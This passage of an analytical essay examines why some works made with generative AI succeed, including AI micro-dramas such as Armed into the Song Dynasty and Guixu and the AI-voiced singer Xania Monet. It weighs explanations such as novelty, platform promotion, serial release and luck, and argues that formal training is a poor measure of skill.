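The publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. Such an analysis can't establish who put the AI text there or how much a person shaped it. The case is weak evidence of what readers like, but it shows that a large publisher thought the book worth publishing. It also shows another way AI use can reduce an author's sales, since the publisher withdrew the book before most readers could judge it.

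The song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered *Billboard*'s Adult R&B Airplay chart in autumn 2025. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, wrote the words and used Suno to create the music and the voice of an invented singer, Xania Monet. The chart counts radio plays, so it measures what programmers chose to broadcast and only indirectly what listeners wanted. Jones's record deal had already made the news, and curiosity about an AI singer may have helped.

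### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that speak against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of stories or images from outside the profession | *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, *Zombie Scavenger*, Xania Monet | None, but people who fail often have such knowledge too |
| Many releases | *Armed into the Song Dynasty* | Coral Hart |
| Serial release with audience feedback | *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, *Guixu* | *Zombie Scavenger* |
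| An existing following | *Guixu* | *Zombie Scavenger*, whose maker a producer had to search for |
| Novelty of AI | Xania Monet | *Sanxingdui*, *Armed into the Song Dynasty* |
| Promotion by a platform | Possibly all the videos | None that rules it out |
| Luck | All | Earlier successes by Jiang and Zhang Hansheng |

Knowledge from outside the profession is a plausible explanation for a hit, but it is too easy to find after the fact. Zhang Hansheng read web novels for years while caring for his father, and he chose the novel that the team adapted. Millions of other people also read web novels, and part of the storytelling skill in his series belongs to the novelist. Zhang told The Paper, a Chinese news site, that many people make historical dramas that don't become hits.

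Making many works probably helped his team to learn, but Hart's sales show that volume alone doesn't produce a hit. After its success, the team cut its output from as many as 20 dramas a month to fewer than ten so that it could spend more time on each, but that later change can't explain the earlier hit. Repeated attempts within one work don't guarantee success either. Chen (2026) reports in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* that the makers of *Sanxingdui* generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images and over 100 versions of the whole film in two years. The film cost more than 10 million yuan and earned less than a fifth of that in its first three weeks in cinemas.

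Nearly all micro-dramas come out in episodes, so serial release alone can't explain why some succeed and others fail, but it does give a series time to build an audience. About 3 million people had registered to watch season 11 of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* by early November, and about 6 million have now registered for season 12. Viewer feedback may have improved the later seasons, but cumulative advantage would produce the same growth even if the quality hadn't changed.

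*Sanxingdui* was also a novelty, since it was promoted as the first film of its kind. By August, most new micro-dramas used AI, so AI alone couldn't have made *Armed into the Song Dynasty* stand out. Its plot may have, because its soldiers run out of ammunition and fuel, whereas heroes in many time-travel stories have magical help.

The team behind *Guixu* chose not to buy advertising, but the drama app Hongguo still affected the series' exposure by deciding whom to show it to. Its page also has a badge marking it as a hit, which a series gets after becoming popular and which may then attract more viewers. An outsider would need Hongguo's records to separate these effects from the appeal of the work.

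Zhang Hansheng attributes much of his success to luck. His group had reportedly made nearly 40 dramas. If each had a 0.5% chance of becoming a hit, about the rate for AI dramas on Douyin, a group with 40 would have an 18% chance of at least one hit and a 1.7% chance of two or more. His group had two, counting his earlier drama that passed 100 million plays. Luck could still explain this, because if 1,000 groups each made 40 dramas, about 17 would have two or more hits by chance, and journalists would interview those groups.

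### Untrained but not unskilled

The video hits show that people can find a large audience without a film degree or a career in the industry, but not that skill is unimportant. Jiang had won a competition before he made *Guixu*, so judges had recognized his ability before the hit could influence them. Zhang Hansheng had more than a year of practice and two fairly successful dramas. Liu had worked as a photographer, which probably taught him something about composition.

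Zhang Hansheng's group also selects its members by skill. It doesn't ask for qualifications, but applicants must submit a finished clip, which tests ability more directly than a degree would. The group stops working with people who can't meet its standard, and some members earn money only for the minutes of video that pass review.

Formal training is therefore a poor measure of skill in this kind of work. An experiment that sorted people by profession would have counted Jiang and Zhang Hansheng as novices, and their good results would have made it look as if AI had narrowed the gap between novices and experts. It would have classified them better using a past competition entry or a short work sample.

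Practice isn't enough either. Many of Zhang Hansheng's fellow students gave up, and he told The Paper that many AI drama companies he knew had closed in the second half of 2026. Jiang advises beginners to keep their jobs, because they may spend money for months and earn nothing.

Untrained people can also have hits without generative tools. Sixth Tone's *Handmade* describes *Enemy*, an eight-episode drama that an amateur team made with their own savings and no AI. It passed 800 million views, or about 100 million per episode, roughly eight times the average for *Armed into the Song Dynasty*. Novelty may have helped *Enemy* too, since much of the public discussion was about the team's decision not to use AI. Finding out whether generative tools have made hits by untrained people more common would require counting everyone who tried, with and without the tools, including people no journalist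 interviewed.
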